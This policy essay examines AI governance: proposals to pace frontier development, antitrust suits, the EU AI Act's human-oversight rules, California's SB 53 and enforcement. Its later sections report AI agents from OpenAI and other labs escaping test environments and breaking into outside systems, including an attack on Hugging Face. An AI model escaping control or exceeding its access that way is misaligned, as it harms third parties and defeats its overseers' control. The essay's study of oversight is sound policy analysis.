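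Other critics think pacing would favour the largest companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established firms could afford to comply with the rules. It also doubts the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that the word "frontier" shields leading companies from competition while sounding like statesmanship. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, argued more broadly in 2023 that strict controls on developing AI would concentrate power in the few organisations that still had access to the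 best models.

Howard's worry is hard to dismiss, and the race model strengthens it. If fewer competitors mean less danger, safety conflicts with spreading power more widely. But a limit on the most capable models doesn't necessarily favour the leaders, since it holds them back while smaller companies catch up. A rule that exempts small developers would entrench incumbents less than one that gives everyone the same paperwork. The doubts about evaluators are a reason for a public body, rather than the company being evaluated, to choose and pay them.

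### Whether China would stop

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said of a Chinese lead in AI that "Nothing else would matter". President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. They fear that the United States, like a company that slows down alone, would get −1 if it held back and China did not.

The letter asked for tools that several countries could use, not for an unconditional American slowdown. Bessent's objection is strong against such a slowdown, but applied to the letter's request, it becomes a concern about whether China would join an agreement and whether anyone could catch it cheating.

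Amodei wants to combine a slower pace at home with tighter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies have time to be careful. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. That sprint ends when the second country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more good than another export ban.

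Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's plan. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily as saying that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global". That is a fair criticism of a plan that puts coordination among democracies first, but it leaves open what terms China would accept.

Checking compliance may be harder still. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful model, however, looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

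Inspectors would therefore need access to the computers or to reliable records from them. MIRI has worked on one possible method, in which a company records enough detail about a model's computation that anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same internal numbers. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of a data centre's reported work and check whether the results match. Nobody has shown that this would work across rival countries, and it would miss computers that a country had hidden. These gaps are a good reason to start work on the tools before anyone needs them.

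### The antitrust dispute

Companies that agree to slow down together may also violate competition law. Amodei acknowledged this in his 12 September essay. He wanted the US government to arrange talks between the companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

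Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the alleged agreement to July and cites the *Pacing the Frontier* letter's passage about competitive pressure.

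The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if profit-making companies control safety through deals among themselves.

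The evidence of an agreement looks thin, since it consists largely of public statements, and the July letter was addressed to the government. But there is still a legal risk, because in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers restrict competition among themselves in the name of safety, and courts could treat AI companies the same way. Each company could then hold back alone, which in the game leaves it worse off, but the companies could not promise each other to do so. An antitrust waiver would let them discuss an agreement, but they would still not know who was keeping it, and the public would have no say in it. The plaintiffs' own argument lends support to rules that a government makes and enforces.

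### Proposals in the states, Washington and abroad

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had already called for a mutual pacing framework, in which companies would slow down together. The statement, issued on 3 September by the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, described the summer's incidents as a warning shot. A state cannot negotiate with China, though it can set rules for companies that do business there.

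On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary arrangement that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

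Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company that backs out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Anthropic is a good example of a company that has withdrawn such a commitment. On 30 November he proposed five elements for a federal law:

a. Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.

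b. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.

c. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.

d. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve later ones.

e. The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without matching safeguards.

States could still pass stricter laws in most areas. The last element would make the companies' old promises to pause binding, since someone other than the company would decide when the limit had been reached.

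Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal hours later. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a threshold. They did not say who would enforce this. They suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the main measure. Pachocki admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, so for now those figures would be a poor basis for a penalty.

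Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, and Casar answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from July. Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026) supported the letter and called for mandatory rules, especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. Amodei also backs three bills to tighten controls on chips, which would pressure China but not slow any American company.

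Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could help them agree on what to measure, though its members would be the companies it was meant to hold to account.

The closest thing to international progress is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China around the time of a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline would not restrict what either country trains, but it would let one government warn the other when a system had escaped control, and such warnings might slowly make both more willing to accept limits.

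## What binding law asks of designers: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Two existing laws go further than the White House accord, which does not oblige any company to build its systems differently. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design some AI systems so that people can oversee them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, mostly requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

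### A hiring tool under Article 14

The AI Act's most detailed design rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts the main duty on the provider. In the European Commission's current text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must identify the oversight measures before selling it. Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do afterwards.

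Suppose a retailer buys a tool that scores job applicants and rejects those with the lowest scores. The first column of the table lists what Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to do, and the other columns show how the tool's developer and the retailer might comply.

| The overseer must be able to | The provider might | The retailer would |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | State which jobs it tested the tool on, and flag sudden changes in who gets rejected | Appoint a trained recruiter and keep the tool's logs for at least six months |
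| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Hide the score until the recruiter has read the application | Train recruiters and give them time to disagree |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explain that a score of 72 is a rank among applicants, not a 72% chance of doing the job well | Use the scores only as the instructions allow |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Let the recruiter restore a rejected applicant | Give the recruiter the authority to do so |
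| Stop it safely | Add a button that halts the scoring without sending out any rejections | Suspend the tool if it seems to threaten people's rights, and tell the provider and the authorities |

The retailer would also have to tell applicants that it was using the tool on them. Before using a similar tool on its own staff, it would have to tell them and their representatives.

Together these requirements come close to human oversight in the full sense. They also give one person both knowledge and authority, which Uber's test operation failed to do. But Article 14 lets the provider either build a measure into the system, "when technically feasible", or identify one for the deployer to carry out. A provider could therefore build the stop button but address over-reliance only in the manual, much as Uber relied on a phone policy to keep its operators watching the road.

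A recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret the Act, goes further. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. That would rule out relying on an instruction in an agent's prompt, though a recital does not create a duty by itself.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties binds the seller of the hiring tool yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a week earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A tool on the market before the design duties take effect will be exempt from them unless its provider later changes the design significantly.

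The EU delayed the duty because many of the technical standards did not exist yet. That is a fair reason to delay fines but a weaker one for delaying the whole duty, since a company does not need a European standard to let a recruiter restore a rejected applicant. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already written a guide to Article 14.

Other parts of the Act do apply. It has banned some practices since February 2025, including most uses of tools that infer people's emotions at work. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI. A ban on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules on general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to frontier developers, have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been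 able to enforce them since August 2026.

### General-purpose models and unreadable reasoning

The strictest of these rules cover models that present "systemic risk". These are usually models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, though the AI Office can add or exempt particular models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including harm from loss of control.

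A voluntary code of practice explains how they can do this. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, which has compared the main frontier AI laws. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Neither the Act nor the code bans recurrent depth or sets a limit on how much reasoning a model may do without writing it down. The code mentions ways of making the chain of thought transparent only as an example of a newer safeguard. But three of its provisions could affect a choice of architecture:

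a. Before a model goes on the EU market, the developer must send the AI Office a report that describes its architecture and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable.

b. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, which may include its chains of thought and internal numbers.

c. The developer should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe.

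If OpenAI followed the code, the AI Office has received a description of Astra's architecture that the public still lacks. The office can also run its own evaluations and demand changes. In principle, it could decide that a design had made a model too hard to monitor, and that the developer had not shown that the risk of losing control was acceptable.

The weakness is that the report is only due before the model goes on sale, by which time the developer has already paid for the training and can hardly change the architecture. An official would need to be very confident to reject a finished model over a property when specialists still disagree about how to measure it. Reviewing the plans earlier would help, and a measure such as opaque serial depth would make that possible.

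### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. They must do four main things:

a. Publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it.

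b. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises those assessments and says how far outsiders took part.

c. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

d. Send the same office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

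The law requires a company to follow its own framework while that framework is in effect, but it does not prescribe how to design a model. A researcher who wants a safeguard built can therefore point to a legal duty only if the company has committed to that safeguard in its framework.

The rule on internal use is valuable because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing before release. However, the company writes the summaries the rule requires, and they go to officials.

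A framework has to cover any loss of control that could contribute to a catastrophe. But when a loss of control injures nobody, the developer usually has to report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore go unreported, even though an engineer would regard an escape without injuries as a near miss that people should study.

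OpenAI seems to accept that there is a gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security.

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The AI Act allows a fine of up to 3%, or $600 million for the same company. SB 53's fines could add up if a company broke several rules, but one alone would not deter a developer from doing something profitable.

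New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and covers the same risks. It requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report most incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law that will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. METR points out that the auditor will check whether the company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

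### Making managers answer personally

All these duties fall on organisations. If a developer breaks SB 53 or the AI Act, the company pays the penalty, and no chief scientist or research lead has to explain their part in it to a regulator. The EU's code goes a little further. It asks companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk internally and to give those who hold it enough staff, money and information, but these people answer to the company.

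Britain tried a different approach in finance. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, an example of the problem of many hands. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires a regulator to approve the most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager, but it must show that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify every year that less senior staff whose jobs could do significant harm are fit to do them.

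Two cases show how this works. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The second case, which is closer to system design, began the same year, when the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the platform was ready.

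A similar rule for AI could require each frontier developer to name one executive responsible for whether people can monitor its models and another for whether they can stop them. At OpenAI, the first would probably be Jakub Pachocki. If the company approved a deeper architecture, a regulator could ask that executive what he had done beforehand to check its effect on monitoring, without needing to find out which engineer proposed it. As with a licence, a successor more willing to approve such a design would face the same question. Certification could extend some of this responsibility to senior researchers without licensing everyone who writes AI code.

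One serious difficulty is that "reasonable steps" are hard to define when experts disagree about the risk, as they did over Astra. Another is that a company might give the title to someone with too little power, who would then take the blame for a decision made above them. Abarca's fine was small compared with the bank's, and some readers will think he was punished for a wider failure. Before approving anyone, a regulator would have to check that they had the power to delay a release. Even so, this approach seems a better way to reach system architects than a fine that shareholders pay.

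### When oversight exists only on paper

A law that requires human oversight may not produce any. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms in government. He found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected, since they often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. He also thought such policies did harm, because having a human involved makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its maker blame someone else.

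Later experiments mostly support his first point. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced.

Experiments on hiring have found similar results. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with a neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. With a severely biased AI, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. In another experiment, run by a team that included staff of the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany making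 hiring or lending decisions were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

Suppose the retailer's tool wrongly rejects 50 people out of every 1,000, and the recruiter reviews every rejection but catches one mistake in five. Forty people still lose their chance of a job, and the retailer can truthfully say that a human checked every rejection.

Defenders of Article 14 can fairly reply that the Act is better than many of the policies Green criticised, because it names over-reliance as a problem and requires deployers to choose overseers with the training and authority to disagree. The experiments also tested people on single cases, with advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. An overseer who looks at a month of results may notice a pattern that isn't visible in one application, and stopping the tool then would help more people than correcting a single score.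 Design can help too. Wilson and colleagues found that people who first took a test of their own unconscious biases were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

Still, knowing about a bias does little to protect against it, and Article 14 does not require the provider to show that oversight works. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight worked before they used an algorithm, and to let the public review that evidence. A regulator could ask the provider for similar evidence. The provider could insert known errors into the tool's output, have ordinary recruiters use it for a week, and count how many errors they caught. If they caught one in five, the provider would need to redesign the tool or stop presenting the recruiter as a safeguard.

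The Act has one stronger rule, which requires two competent people to each confirm an identification by certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. This provides a check if one overseer fails, but both can make the same mistake, and police and border authorities can be exempt.

### The case against detailed rules

The most common objection is that technology changes faster than law. Article 14 will first bind the seller of a hiring tool more than three years after the Act passed. By then, the tool may be an agent that interviews applicants itself. SB 53 avoids some of this problem by letting each company write its own framework and update it as its models change, but it then relies on companies to set themselves demanding rules. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by specifying the result they want, such as a stop command that ends work already under way, and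 letting engineers decide how to achieve it.

Thresholds can also go out of date. One based on the number of training operations is easy to check, but it would miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for frontier developers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. His group estimates that a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of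 AI, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate has little bearing on SB 53, which mostly spares small companies.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, is harder to dismiss. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety tests before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry. His stated reason was that a law covering only the most advanced models might give the public a false sense of security (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that its successor, SB 53, lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies.

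OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants a stricter SB 53. Its motive may be that it already pays for extensive monitoring and wants its rivals to pay too. The lawn mower rule worked the same way, and the public gains from the monitoring whatever OpenAI's motives are.

Federal pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by a national law, could make much of this moot. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but neither his order nor the White House proposals that followed is a statute. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Democrats won both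 houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of the reworked version that would spare stronger state laws.

One national standard would be simpler, and a state cannot deal well with a danger that crosses borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. But he objects to a provision that would stop states from acting for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". The speed of change is therefore as much a reason to avoid freezing state law as it is to avoid writing detailed rules.

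### Enforcement so far

The AI Office first used its new powers at the end of August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent formal requests for information about safety and security to some of the most advanced developers, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

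The Commission may not have the power to punish what happened. The amended Act (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026) does not apply to research or testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in a closed environment, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks. If that argument fails, the EU's law on loss of control will not cover research and testing before release, the stage at which developers have most visibly lost control.

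California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and for public nuisance. Both claims rest on laws far older than SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta summed up the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

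OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. If every company has the problem, that is a weak defence for any one company, but it is a reason for a rule that covers the whole industry.

A company can change a voluntary commitment without penalty, but if it tells customers it is keeping a promise while breaking it, it may be deceiving them. If the court accepts the claim about misleading the public, companies will have to be more careful in describing their safeguards. Some may respond by promising less, which is one reason to have a law that also sets a minimum. The FRONTIER Act would preserve laws that apply to every business, so a suit like this could probably go ahead even if Congress displaced SB 53.

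California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Even if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. An order to monitor every test would cost OpenAI far more and do more to protect the public.
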